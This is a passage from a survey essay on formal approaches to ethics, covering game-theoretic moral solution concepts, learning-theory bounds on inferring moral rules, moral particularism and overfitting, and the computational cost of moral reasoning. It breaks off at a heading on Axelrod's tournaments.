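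A modeller could subtract something from player 2's payoff for betrayal, but would first have to know which acts are betrayals. That depends on what player 1 could have had without trusting player 2 and on what else player 2 could have done. Because these are facts about how the whole game would go, Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a modeller has to work out the players' moral preferences while solving the game, not beforehand.

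### Solving the game more than once

Letchford, Conitzer and Jain had already proposed a way to do this in *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games* (2008). Conitzer and colleagues illustrate it with a parking game. A driver waiting for a spot is blocking the car behind her. If she keeps waiting, she gets 3 and the other driver gets 0. If she moves aside, he can drive past, which gives her 4 and him 1, or steal the spot, which gives her 0 and him 3.

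1. Solve the game for selfish drivers. He would steal the spot, because 3 is more than 1. She foresees this and waits, so she gets 3 and he gets 0.
2. Change his preferences. He now wants her to get at least the 3 she would have had, unless that would leave him with less than the 0 he would have had.
3. Solve the game again. Stealing would leave her with 0, so he drives past. She can now rely on him, and she moves aside. She gets 4 and he gets 1.

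Repeating steps 2 and 3 changes nothing here, but the exception in step 2 matters. If driving past gave him −1 instead of 1, his duty would lapse, he would steal the spot, and she would go on waiting. So the rule forbids him to profit from her trust at her expense, unless honouring that trust would leave him worse off than if she hadn't trusted him.

In the trust game, the rule requires player 2 to return at least what player 1 sent. If she sends $50, he can satisfy it by returning $50 and keeping $100. She then has the $100 she started with and has gained nothing by trusting him. The rule forbids betrayal but does not require a fair division, so the $75 in the example is more than he has to return.

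The selfish solution gives Claudia and Laura 1 each. Laura then wants Claudia to get at least 1. If Claudia helps, she will get that much only if Laura keeps her promise, which gives Laura 2. So Claudia helps and Laura repays her, even if they never meet again. Gauthier tried to derive the same result from self-interest. Letchford and his co-authors instead give Laura a decent preference, so their concept describes a trustworthy person but gives the Foole no reason to become one.

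The concept covers only games with two players and perfect information, in which everyone can see every move made so far, as in chess. It does not cover the soldiers at the pass, because neither sees what the other does. Adding a third player would raise a new question, because someone whom two people have trusted may be unable to protect both from loss. The starting point also raises a moral difficulty, because the selfish solution determines what each player is owed. A player who does well in that solution by threatening the other therefore keeps the advantage, much as Matthew did in his bargain with Luke.

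In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer accepts that a framework for a single ethical issue will necessarily have limited use. He thinks moral reasoning has no widely accepted framework comparable to probability theory for reasoning under uncertainty or game theory for strategic reasoning, and he doesn't expect one soon.

### What if everyone did the same?

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo moralis*, changed the players' preferences but not the solution concept. Their homo moralis cares partly about her own material payoff and partly about what that payoff would be if everyone acted as she does. They proved that this mixture is evolutionarily stable under certain conditions, including that people can't observe each other's preferences.

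Write x for her act, y for the other player's act, π for her material payoff and κ for her moral weight, a number from 0 to 1. She maximises

(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x).

A player with κ = 0 is the selfish player of economics textbooks. A player with κ = 1, whom Alger and Weibull call homo kantiensis, ignores what the other player actually does.

If a homo moralis player in the standard dilemma expects the other player to cooperate, cooperating is worth 2 to her and defecting is worth 3(1 − κ) + 1κ, which is 3 − 2κ. So she cooperates if κ is at least 1/2. The patience threshold in the repeated game was also 1/2, because both thresholds equal the gain from cheating divided by the drop from the cheating payoff to the mutual defection payoff. A selfish player in the repeated game fears that her defection will lead to mutual defection later, while homo moralis considers mutual defection only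 as a hypothetical.

If she expects the other player to defect, cooperating is worth 2κ to her and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is again κ = 1/2. When κ is above 1/2, she cooperates even with people who exploit her, and gets a material payoff of 0. By contrast, Gauthier's constrained maximizer would defect against anyone she recognised as a cheat.

An altruist adds the other player's material payoff to her own with some weight α. Facing a cooperator, she compares 2 + 2α with 3, so she too cooperates if α is at least 1/2, and both motives lead to the same choices in this dilemma. They lead to different choices in the earlier game, where the players get 10 each for matching on one option and 1 each for matching on the other. If both are choosing the worse option, an altruist who switches alone brings both of them down to 0, so she stays put however much she cares about the other.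 Homo moralis gets 10κ from switching and 1 from staying, so she switches if κ is more than 1/10. Alger and Weibull (2017) point out in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* that morality, unlike altruism, can eliminate inefficient equilibria of this kind.

But they also found that a little morality can prevent cooperation that selfish players could sustain. In one repeated dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 6, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 10 while the exploited player gets 0. If δ is at least 1/2, selfish players can sustain cooperation by threatening permanent retaliation. If both players instead have a κ of 0.4, defecting against a cooperator is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and cooperating is worth 6, so each is tempted to defect. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and defecting is worth 2, so neither would carry out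 the threat. Both know this, so the threat can't sustain cooperation, however patient they are.

### Roemer's Kantian equilibrium

*Kantian optimization* (Roemer, 2012) changes how players choose. In a Kantian equilibrium, no player would gain if everyone changed their actions in the same way, whereas in a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing alone. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, Kantian players compare only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and they cooperate because that gives each of them a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

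When people differ, changing everyone's contribution "in the same way" can mean different things, so the phrase needs a definition. Roemer (2018) uses two. In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, no player would prefer that everyone's contribution be multiplied by the same number. In an additive one, no player would prefer that everyone's contribution rise or fall by the same amount.

Suppose Ida and Otto maintain a path they share. Each hour that either of them works adds 1 to each person's payoff. The effort of working h hours subtracts h²/18 from Ida's payoff and h²/2 from Otto's, because he has a bad back.

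| | Ida's hours | Otto's hours | Ida's payoff | Otto's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 9 | 1 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| **Multiplicative Kantian** | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| **Additive Kantian** | 18 | 2 | 2 | 18 |

Multiplying both people's hours in the middle row by r gives each of them 16r − 8r², which is highest when r is 1, so neither wants a change. Roemer proved that Kantian equilibria are efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, in games where each player's payoff always rises with the others' contributions, or always falls with them. Both Kantian rows are efficient, but compared with the Nash equilibrium, Otto loses in the middle row and Ida loses in the bottom one. The idea of acting as one would want everyone to act doesn't settle whether they should imagine everyone working a tenth more or everyone working an hour more, and here that choice determines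 which of them loses. Grillo (2026) has since proposed a different model of universalization that guarantees everyone does better than in the Nash equilibrium.

Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, describes further problems. Sometimes everyone does best by acting at random. In a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter, 20 people may each enter their name for a prize, and someone wins only if nobody else enters. If all enter, or none do, nobody wins. The best common policy is for each to enter with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that somebody wins. Istrate proved that finding the best random policy is NP-hard even for two players in identical positions, so probably no method is fast for every such game. And if two policies are equally good for everyone, players who can't communicate may choose different ones and do very badly.

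The philosopher Jon Elster objected that Kantian players engage in magical thinking, since they choose as if their choice could make others choose the same way. Istrate replies that people do reason this way. That answer is good enough if the theory is only meant to describe behaviour. To defend the reasoning itself, one could say that a player works out what is right by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, without expecting anyone to copy her.

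### How far this is from Kant

Kant's own test applies to maxims, which are policies together with their purposes, such as falsely promising repayment to get a loan. Kant asks whether one could will that everyone adopt the maxim. If everyone did, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could get a loan by making them. The policy depends on other people not following it, and for Kant that is enough to make it wrong, regardless of how well off the borrower would be.

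Homo moralis considers what would happen if everyone acted as she does, but a large enough gain from defecting can still change her choice. If κ, the weight she gives to that consideration, is 0.6, she cooperates when a lone defector gets 3. If a lone defector gets 4, the threshold for cooperating rises to 2/3 and she defects. Kant thought duty came before any such gain. Homo kantiensis ignores the gain from defecting alone, but she still chooses whichever act would give her the highest material payoff if everyone chose it.

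Roemer's players don't weigh duty against temptation either, but their test covers only the players' payoffs. Two shops that would both profit from higher prices reach a Kantian equilibrium by forming a cartel, because their customers aren't players in the game. According to Istrate, Roemer recognises that the connection with Kant's ideas is loose.

### The runaway train

All these models start from who can do what, in which order, and what each outcome is worth to each player. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which this information isn't enough. A runaway train will kill player 2 unless player 1 diverts it to another track, where it will kill player 3. If a death counts as −100, the payoffs for players 1, 2 and 3 are 0, −100 and 0 if player 1 does nothing, and 0, 0 and −100 if player 1 diverts the train.

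Swapping players 2 and 3 turns one branch of this tree into the other. The labels "do nothing" and "divert the train" help the reader but aren't formally part of the game, so a solution concept that uses only the tree has no basis for preferring either branch. Yet many people, including philosophers, think diverting the train is wrong because it kills someone, whereas doing nothing only allows someone to die.

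Conitzer and his co-authors suggest marking one action at every decision point as the passive one. The tree is then no longer symmetric, so a solution concept can treat active harm as worse, though how much worse is still an open question. A flat ban on active harm would conflict with most people's approval of diverting a trolley from five people to one. The mark also doesn't distinguish that case from pushing a man off a footbridge, since both acts are active and both kill one person to save five. The modeller also has to decide which action is passive before drawing the tree, even where philosophers disagree, as they do about whether a doctor who switches off a ventilator kills the patient or lets him die.

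Other moral considerations, such as desert and roles, would need their own additions. If a player deserves less because of something he did earlier in the game, a concept like Letchford's might already take that into account, but a criminal conviction from years before would have to be added to the game's description. A doctor who can save either her own patient or someone else's faces two branches as symmetric as those in the train case, but many people would think she owes more to her own patient.

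A game tree leaves out the wording of a dilemma, so two descriptions of the same facts produce the same tree and the same verdict. A model built on the tree therefore can't reproduce framing effects.

### Can payoffs encode any verdict?

A critic might say that none of this machinery is necessary. If the modeller subtracts 1 from player 1's payoff for diverting the train, ordinary game theory has her leave it alone. If the modeller subtracts 80 from player 2's payoff for keeping the whole $150, he prefers to return $75, because that leaves him with 75 rather than 70. This method always works because only one path leads to each endpoint of a game tree, so the payoff there can depend on everything that happened on the way. The modeller can turn any consistent set of verdicts into a set of rational choices by assigning a 1 wherever a player did what the modeller approves of and a 0 everywhere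 else.

Payoffs can therefore represent betrayal. But if they can represent any verdict, the model seems to explain nothing, because the modeller only gets back the verdict they put in. This criticism is right about payoffs chosen case by case. The modeller chose the 80 only to make player 2 return the money.

Theorists can meet this objection by restricting how the moral part of a payoff depends on the material part, and then using the same formula in every game. If someone who cooperates in the standard dilemma is homo moralis, her κ must be at least 1/2. She must therefore also abandon the worse option in the game with two ways of matching, where any κ over 1/10 is enough. If she doesn't, no value of κ fits her, and the theory is wrong about her. Experimenters have estimated such weights from people's choices in the laboratory. The rule of Letchford and colleagues can be tested in the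 same way. It predicts that the second driver will pass if passing gives him 1 and steal the spot if it gives him −1, and nobody may adjust these numbers afterwards to make the prediction fit.

A theory of right and wrong also has to be compared with people's moral judgements, and Conitzer and colleagues would use machine learning to do this. The classification given by a game-theoretic concept, for example that stealing the parking spot is a betrayal, could be added as a feature to a dataset of cases that people have labelled. Training a model on these cases could then show how much that feature helps to predict the labels. If other features improve the predictions, they may point to something missing from the concept.

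## Statistical learning theory applied to moral judgement

Anyone who trains a model on labelled cases, as Conitzer and his co-authors propose, needs to know how many cases to collect. The toy table of promises and lies had five training cases, and eight rules fitted them all. Learning theory provides a way to calculate how many cases would have been enough, but the number depends on which rules the learner considers.

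### How many cases are enough

Let e be the generalisation error we will tolerate, say 0.05, and call a rule bad if its error is larger than that. A bad rule gets each new case right with a probability of at most 0.95, so it gets ten independent cases all right at most 60 per cent of the time, and 100 cases at most 0.6 per cent of the time. A single bad rule is therefore easy to expose, but if a learner is considering 59,049 rules, we might expect as many as 350 bad ones to get all 100 cases right by luck.

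In general, a bad rule survives n cases with a probability of at most (1 − e)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−en). If H is the hypothesis class, the set of rules from which the learner may choose, and |H| is the number of rules in it, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H| exp(−en). Let d be the chance of failure we are prepared to tolerate. Setting |H| exp(−en) equal to d and solving for n gives

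n = (1/e) ln(|H|/d),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With that many cases, a learner who picks any rule that has made no mistakes will have one with an error of at most e, except with probability d. The derivation assumes that the labels are correct and that at least one rule in the class is perfect.

Suppose we record ten yes-or-no features of each act, and set both e and d to 0.05. A simple conjunction is a rule whose conditions must all hold, such as "an act is wrong if it breaks a promise and does not prevent serious harm". The rule can require each feature, require its absence or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules. The formula gives 20 × ln(59,049/0.05), or about 280 cases.

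Now suppose the learner allows every possible rule. Ten features make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of case, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. The formula now gives 14,256 cases, about 14 for every kind that exists. A learner with that much data would hardly need a rule, because she could look up the verdict on almost any kind that came up often. If she met a kind she had never seen, her data would tell her nothing, since exactly half of the rules that fit them would call it wrong. She would have memorised up to 1,024 separate verdicts and learned nothing general. (The formula gives a number that is certainly enough, and fewer may do. If all the kinds were equally common, she would have met about 95 per cent of them after some 3,070 cases.)

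The learner needs fewer cases only because it rules out most rules in advance, and it may rule out the right one. No conjunction fits even the five training cases in the toy table. Ann's act was wrong though she told no lie, and the car dealer's was wrong though he broke no promise. A conjunction that covers both can't include a condition about promises or lies, so the only condition left is that the act prevents no serious harm. Ben's returning his book on time also meets that condition, so the rule would classify it as wrong.

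In a more promising class, each rule treats every feature as an offence, an excuse or irrelevant, and an act is wrong if it involves at least one offence and no excuse. Ten features again give at most 3¹⁰ rules, so 280 cases are again enough. The only rule in this class that fits all five training cases in the toy table is the emergency rule, under which lies and broken promises are wrong unless they prevent serious harm. The no-lies rule also fits those cases, but it isn't in this class, because here anything that excuses a broken promise also excuses a lie. People who think lying is never excusable would reject this class before seeing any cases. The formula can't settle whether they are right, because the only property of the class it uses is the number of rules.

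If no rule in the class is perfect, the learner has to look for the one with the lowest error, which takes more data. For a class of 59,049 rules, a standard version of the bound requires about 2,900 cases. The chosen rule's error is then at most ten percentage points above that of the best rule in the class, with the same 5 per cent chance of failure.

### Measuring flexibility

Many moral considerations, such as how much harm an act does, are matters of degree. This allows infinitely many possible rules, so a formula that depends on the number of rules is useless. In 1968 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided this problem by measuring how flexible a class of rules is instead of counting the rules. Their measure is now called the VC dimension.

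The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a class might contain every rule of the form "wrong if the harm exceeds a certain amount". A single act can get either label, depending on the threshold. But with two acts, no threshold makes the milder one wrong and the more harmful one acceptable, so the VC dimension of this class is 1.

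Each act can also be a dot on a plane, with harm on the horizontal axis and benefit on the vertical axis. Each rule is then a straight line with the wrong acts on one side. These rules can produce all eight possible labellings of three dots that aren't in a row, but they can't produce every labelling of four dots, wherever the dots are. If the four dots are the corners of a square, for example, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of these rules is therefore 3, although there are infinitely many lines.

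*Reliable Reasoning*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's review of Harman and Kulkarni's 2007 book of the same name, explains why the VC dimension matters. If it is finite, one can calculate how many cases will make the learner's rule almost as good as the best in the class, with as high a probability as one likes. If it is infinite, no number of cases can guarantee this. Moral theories can easily have an infinite VC dimension. For example, "Wrong if the harm exceeds a certain amount, except in the following cases" has one if the list of exceptions can be any length, because some version of it will fit any set of verdicts.

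Vapnik proposed structural risk minimization for a learner who doesn't know in advance how flexible to be. She arranges classes of rules in order, each containing the one before. She then adds a penalty to the training error of the best rule in each class, and uses the class with the lowest total. The penalty grows with the flexibility of the class and shrinks as the number of cases rises. Because the classes in the table below are finite, the penalty can be √(ln(|H|/d)/2n), with d set to 0.01 for each class. The table shows the totals for 500 cases with invented training errors.

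| Class of rules | Number of rules | Training error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature makes an act wrong | 10 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 28.3% |
| Offences and excuses | 59,049 | 6.0% | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| Every possible rule | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.0% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

The total is a ceiling on the generalisation error. The unrestricted class fits the data perfectly, but its ceiling is worse than the error rate of a coin toss. (A Bayesian learner can get a similar effect by giving complicated rules a low probability at the outset.)

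Kelly and Mayo-Wilson object to using this method to find true theories, because Vapnik designed it for prediction. When data are scarce, it will often select a rule that is simpler than the true one, even if the person using it knows how complicated the true one is. An ethicist with few trustworthy verdicts might likewise predict best with a theory she knows to be false. That is acceptable if she wants a guide to conduct, but the theory won't explain why acts are wrong.

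### Judging a case without a rule

So far the learner has inferred a rule from cases and applied it to new ones. Vapnik also described transduction, in which the learner classifies the new cases at hand without first settling on a rule for all cases. She uses both the labelled cases and the features of the new, unlabelled ones.

Suppose a head teacher scores pupils' lies from 0 to 10 for seriousness. She has already decided that a lie scoring 2 was not wrong and that one scoring 8 was. If she puts the boundary halfway between them, at 5, a new lie that scores 6 is wrong. If she uses transduction, she looks at all the lies waiting for a verdict before she sets the boundary. If they score 3, 4, 5 and 6, the widest gap is between 6 and 8, so she puts the boundary there and none of the four is wrong. If similar cases usually deserve the same label, the boundary is more likely to run through a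 gap than through a cluster. The unlabelled cases then help to locate it, and transduction can make fewer mistakes than a rule learned from the two labelled cases alone.

In 2005 Gilbert Harman argued that transduction supports a weak form of moral particularism. If transduction is sometimes more reliable than first inferring a rule, it can be reasonable to use it. Someone who uses it judges a case without having accepted, even tacitly, an exceptionless principle that covers it. So a moral judgement can be justified without a prior principle. This particularism is weak because it concerns only justification. There might still be true moral principles that nobody needs to know to judge well.

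If the lies told by the waiting pupils score 5, 6 and 7, the widest gap is between 2 and 5, and the method now classes the lie that scores 6 as wrong. Its verdict on a lie therefore depends on which other lies are being judged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that both sides of the debate usually accept supervenience, the principle that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference. Two identical lies can't differ in wrongness merely because a teacher judged them alongside different lies. Harman can reply that he is talking about what the teacher has reason to believe, which may change with her evidence while the facts stay the same. But she would then need some reason to think that the line between wrong and excusable lies falls where there are few lies, and it is hard to see what that would be.

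Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, objected that half of the idea was old. John Stuart Mill had described inference directly from one case to another in the nineteenth century, and Bertrand Russell defended it in the twentieth. Russell argued that if our evidence is that certain other men have died, we should infer directly that Socrates will die rather than first infer that all men are mortal, because the general claim is less probable. Likewise, we can be surer that the car dealer's lie was wrong than that every lie is. Thagard added that psychologists have long studied this kind of inference in work on analogies, neural networks, and theories that people store a concept as a collection of examples.

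In *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) point out that some of these methods do involve rules. A trained neural network with fixed connections turns any set of features into a classification, and so does a method that copies the verdict on the most similar stored example. Each therefore defines a rule, even if nobody has written it down. Transduction is distinctive because it uses information about which new cases have come up.

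This defends the novelty of transduction but somewhat weakens Harman's argument. If copying the nearest example counts as following a rule, then so does much of what looks like judgement without principles. The argument must then rest on transduction in the strict sense, and Thagard knew of no experimental evidence that people can use information about upcoming cases when they learn concepts. Harman himself had called it a difficult empirical question whether people use transduction at all. His argument shows only that someone could be justified in this way.

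Thagard also thought that reliability was too narrow a goal, because people want explanations and useful conclusions as well as accurate predictions. Having seen many drunks, I may correctly classify a staggering stranger as drunk, but I need the generalisation that alcohol impairs motor control to explain the staggering. Moral judgement seems to need explanation even more. The pupil whose lie scored 6 is entitled to hear what was wrong with it, and learning that the widest gap in the scores fell below 6 doesn't explain that. Harman and Kulkarni respond that a learner can favour classes of rules that offer understanding, and that they never meant learning theory to cover all inductive reasoning.

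### What exceptions cost

Whether a neural network's rule is a moral principle depends on the definition of a principle. If any function from features to verdicts counts, generalism is trivially true, since every consistent judge's verdicts fit one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers on both sides reject this definition because such functions may be enormous lists full of irrelevant detail that explain nothing. A table of 1,024 verdicts would be a small example. A network's rule can fall between such a list and a principle, as the philosopher Marcello Guarini argued about a network he had trained on moral cases.

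The best-known argument for particularism starts from holism about reasons, the view that a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. The fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it at dinner but a reason not to make it at a funeral. Generalists answer that this variation may follow a pattern. In the class of offences and excuses, for example, a broken promise counts against an act only when there is no excuse, and a learner can still find the right rule from a few hundred cases.

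Learning theory can measure how much complexity holism adds to moral rules. Suppose a rule gives each of ten features a positive or negative score and classifies an act as wrong if the total passes a threshold. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 11. If every pair of features also gets a score, so that humour and mourning together can count differently from either alone, the dimension rises to 56. If every combination of features gets its own score, the dimension rises to 1,024, which is the number of kinds of case, so the learner is back to memorising a verdict for each kind.

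This supports part of an argument by the generalists Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They hold that a wise person can judge new situations reliably only if there is a finite number of considerations that affect one another in regular ways. Someone who learns to judge unfamiliar kinds of case from limited experience must have been choosing among a limited range of rules. But the limits might come from how her mind works rather than from any principle she accepts, and the range need not include a rule that is right in every case. The argument therefore doesn't refute Harman's weak particularism. Particularists who think that any combination of features might reverse a verdict have more difficulty explaining how people learn. Some particularists accept that moral wisdom is a skill that may fail in completely new circumstances, as the mathematics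 would lead us to expect.

### Theories that fit too well

Moral philosophers mostly use what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they agree, and rarely collect hundreds of labelled cases. Harman and Kulkarni think jurors reason in a similar way, adjusting their beliefs until they fit together, and consider the method fragile and rather unreliable. Thagard, who shares their worry, would compare rival practices by how well each achieves its goals, as doctors compare treatments. Learning theory suggests a further reason for concern, which is that reflective equilibrium can remove a disagreement by changing either the rule or the label on a case. It can therefore reach a perfect fit from almost any starting point, so the fit is weak evidence that the rule is right.

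In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers argues that the usual practice in ethics invites overfitting, a mistake that scientists have learned to avoid. A philosopher proposes a theory, someone finds a case where it conflicts with intuition, and the philosopher adds a clause to handle that case. After enough rounds, the theory fits every known case but may be worse at predicting the next one.

A moral theory that fits every intuition in one set of judgements can match new judgements less well than a simpler theory. Suppose a simple theory is correct, and people's intuitions are mistaken in a random tenth of cases. The theory then matches 90 per cent of the intuitions. Patching it until it matches all of them builds every mistake into the theory. Now suppose other people judge the same kinds of case and also make random mistakes a tenth of the time. The patched theory agrees with them when both are right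 (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1), which is 82 per cent of the time, while the simple theory still matches 90 per cent of their judgements.

Powers uses Kant to illustrate the problem. Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means makes no distinction between men and women, yet he defended the husband's superiority in marriage. Powers treats the combination as a model with an extra clause that fits what people around Kant found acceptable, without claiming that Kant actually reasoned this way. The clause is ad hoc and leads to further false predictions, for example that unequal pay and an unequal place in public life are acceptable. A more rigid model would have exposed the judgement about marriage as a possible error.

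The example differs from the arithmetic because most of Kant's contemporaries made the same mistake about marriage, rather than random ones. A theory with the extra clause would therefore have predicted their verdicts on new marriages very well. Statisticians would call the shared mistake a problem of wrong labels, and testing the theory on more of the same people's verdicts would not have revealed it. Powers accepts that overfitting wasn't the only fault in such a model and regards it as a warning sign.

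Contemporary ethicists have many opportunities to make the same mistake. Powers counts 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of a 2022 book by the philosopher Frances Kamm, many with their own variations. In one of Kamm's cases, a tractor is also heading for the five people in the trolley's path. Turning the trolley kills one person, and the impact on that person stops the tractor. In another version, the trolley presses a switch as it turns, and the switch stops the tractor.

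Scientists guard against overfitting by testing a model on data they held back, preferring simpler models, or checking whether several models agree. Powers thinks these methods help little in ethics. Philosophers may not have enough good cases to hold any back, and it is unclear which ones they should hold back. Simplicity can break a tie between theories that are otherwise equally good, but a more complex theory may explain more. Theories agree most on easy cases, which people can already judge without help.

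Powers proposes being more selective about which cases can force a change in a theory. The proposal gives priority to cases that a simple recipe can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. For example, the recipe "harm one person to save several" produces both the original trolley case and the footbridge case. The tractor cases need extra ingredients, so if a theory of harming one to save many gives an odd result there, the modeller may conclude that it shouldn't be applied to them.

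A generalist can answer that moral laws admit no exceptions. On this view, a principle that gives the wrong verdict about a tractor is false, even if it handles ordinary cases well, and the philosopher Gideon Rosen says it is then "back to the drawing board". Powers agrees that anyone looking for the moral law must take such cases into account, but offers the proposal to people building models, which can be useful without being true.

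Powers does not need to concede that much, because people who seek exceptionless laws have as much reason to worry about overfitting as people who build models. A counterexample refutes a principle only if the verdict on it is correct. If intuitions go wrong independently in a tenth of cases, the chance that all 25 of Kamm's are right is 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent. A philosopher who abandons any principle that conflicts with even one of them would therefore abandon the true law 93 per cent of the time.

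Simple, common cases can also have wrong labels, which weakens Powers's proposed remedy. An unequal marriage is about as easy to describe as a trolley problem, so the remedy would not have excluded Kant's misleading case. It is better suited to excluding bizarre cases, where people have little experience and may well answer at random.

### When nobody can check the answer

The guarantees of learning theory depend on where the cases come from, whether their labels are correct and which features the learner records. Engineers can often check all three. In Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's example, a post office wants a computer to recognise the letter Q in handwritten addresses. The new addresses come from the same public as the training examples, and whoever wrote a character knows whether she meant it as a Q.

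Moral cases rarely come from a single stable source. Harman and Kulkarni say the basic theory still works well enough if conditions change slowly, but acting on a rule can change them. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson give the example of predicting lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. The prediction may be accurate, but a government programme to wash everyone's clothes would make it useless without preventing any cancer. A moral rule that relies on a similar clue can fail in the same way. If an ethics committee approves research whenever there is a signed consent form, researchers will learn to get signatures, and a signature will be weaker evidence that anyone really agreed. When a rule for recognising the letter Q stops working, misdirected post soon reveals the failure, but a committee that judges its decisions by the same signatures would not notice that its rule had failed.

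The guarantee also covers only the average error rate. A rule with an error of 5 per cent may make 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and those 50 could include every case in which someone dies. Harman and Kulkarni note that the theory can give some errors more weight than others. Someone then has to decide how much worse it is to permit a wrongful killing than to forbid a harmless lie, a moral question the learner was supposed to help answer.

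Wrong labels, which here are mistaken verdicts in the learner's examples, matter most. If the mistakes are random and affect fewer than half of the verdicts on each kind of case, more data will eventually reveal the majority verdict. But more data only makes the learner more confident of a mistake that everyone shares. When a critic asked how the theory could help jurors, Harman and Kulkarni replied that it would need examples of verdicts known to be correct, and suggested that experienced judges might supply them. This is reasonable for a trial, because new evidence sometimes shows whether the defendant fired the gun. We have no comparable way to check the judges' moral verdicts, so the learner has to defend her choice of judges on other grounds.

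Harman and Kulkarni call choosing features "much more an art than a science". The earlier example of the surprise party showed what happens when a feature is missing. If every rule is allowed, an extra yes-or-no feature roughly doubles the number of cases needed. Adding a feature requires few extra cases if the rules stay simple. With conjunctions, each extra feature triples the number of rules but adds only about 22 cases to the 280. It is therefore sensible to record more features than one thinks will matter. But a learner notices that a feature is missing only when cases that look the same get different verdicts. If the judges all overlook a consideration, as most of Kant's contemporaries overlooked what wives might want, their verdicts will be consistent without it, and the learner will not detect the omission from the data.

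### The cost of working out an answer

Even a learner who has found the right rule may be unable to apply it. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces this problem with a salad bar. If you could judge each ingredient separately, you would simply take the ones you like, and twice as many ingredients would take twice as long. But pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may be delicious separately and horrible together, so finding the best salad can mean considering every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 of them, which would take about 34 years at one a second. At a billion a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 about 37 years. (Stenseke's text has 37 billion years for 60, which is a slip; it would take about 90 ingredients to need that long.)

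In many moral choices, the value of one option depends on which others are chosen. A charity choosing among 30 projects can't rank them one by one if a clinic and a road are each worth little without the other. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, and intractable if the time grows faster, for example by doubling with each added item. Stenseke examines problems that arise from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and finds that most are intractable, especially for an agent who must satisfy the theory perfectly. Some are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve every instance. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

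These results concern the hardest instances of each problem, but an agent may meet mostly easy ones or accept an answer that is good enough. The results also apply to people if human thought is a kind of computation. In that case, it may be impossible for anyone to follow a theory that requires choosing the best of all possible plans. Defenders of such a theory can still use it to explain what makes a plan right, but they need to give people some other method for choosing one.

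In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) try to describe how an agent with limited resources should compromise in its moral reasoning. They distinguish the breadth of this reasoning, which is how many people, groups and relationships the agent represents separately, from its depth, which is how many steps ahead the agent follows the consequences. In their simplest model, reasoning with breadth b and depth H uses αb + βbHᵖ resources, and this total can't exceed a fixed limit. If α, β and p are all 1 and the limit is 120, an agent that represents 10 people and relationships can look 11 steps ahead, one that represents 20 can look 5 steps ahead, and one that represents 40 can look only 2 steps ahead.

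The example is an online network of two extremists, two moderates and a user who connects them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but cause resentment that fades slowly. The table gives the value of each policy by how far ahead the moderator looks. Values closer to zero are better.

| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
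|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead sanctions all three users, because most of the backlash comes after that. Kanwal and colleagues call the resulting loss moral regret, which is about 0.32 in this example. Too little breadth can cause the same loss. If the moderator treats the extremists and the connector as one group, she has to sanction all of them or none, so she can't choose the better policy however far ahead she looks.

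The framework treats ethical theories as different ways of using the budget. Utilitarians represent many people and add up their welfare. Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably object to an act, consider a few people in more depth. Deontologists save effort by excluding some acts from the start, and virtuous people rely on habits they have learned. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures, but think the framework shows how people with the same values can disagree because they simplified the same problem differently. They also suggest that designers of AI systems should aim for moral reasoning that expands with computing power, since copying human judgements may also copy human limitations.

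This plausibly explains some disagreements, such as one between a moderator who looks two steps ahead and one who looks ten. It is less convincing as an account of the theories. The model measures regret against a sum of welfare in which later effects count for less, so a rule against lying is worth having only if it saves computation or leads to better results. A Kantian would say that this leaves out the reason for the rule. The framework also assumes that the agent already knows what is valuable and how her actions will affect it. The figure of 0.32 depends on how much weight Kanwal and colleagues gave to disagreement between users relative to extreme opinions. Two moderators who weigh those harms differently could both look ahead without limit and still choose different policies.

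## Simulated populations and the evolution of cooperation and fairness

People who can't work out the best plan can still copy someone who is doing well. If enough of them do, successful habits spread and unsuccessful ones disappear. Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which strategies that earn more than the others become more common, either because players imitate them or because their users leave more offspring.

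### Axelrod's tournaments

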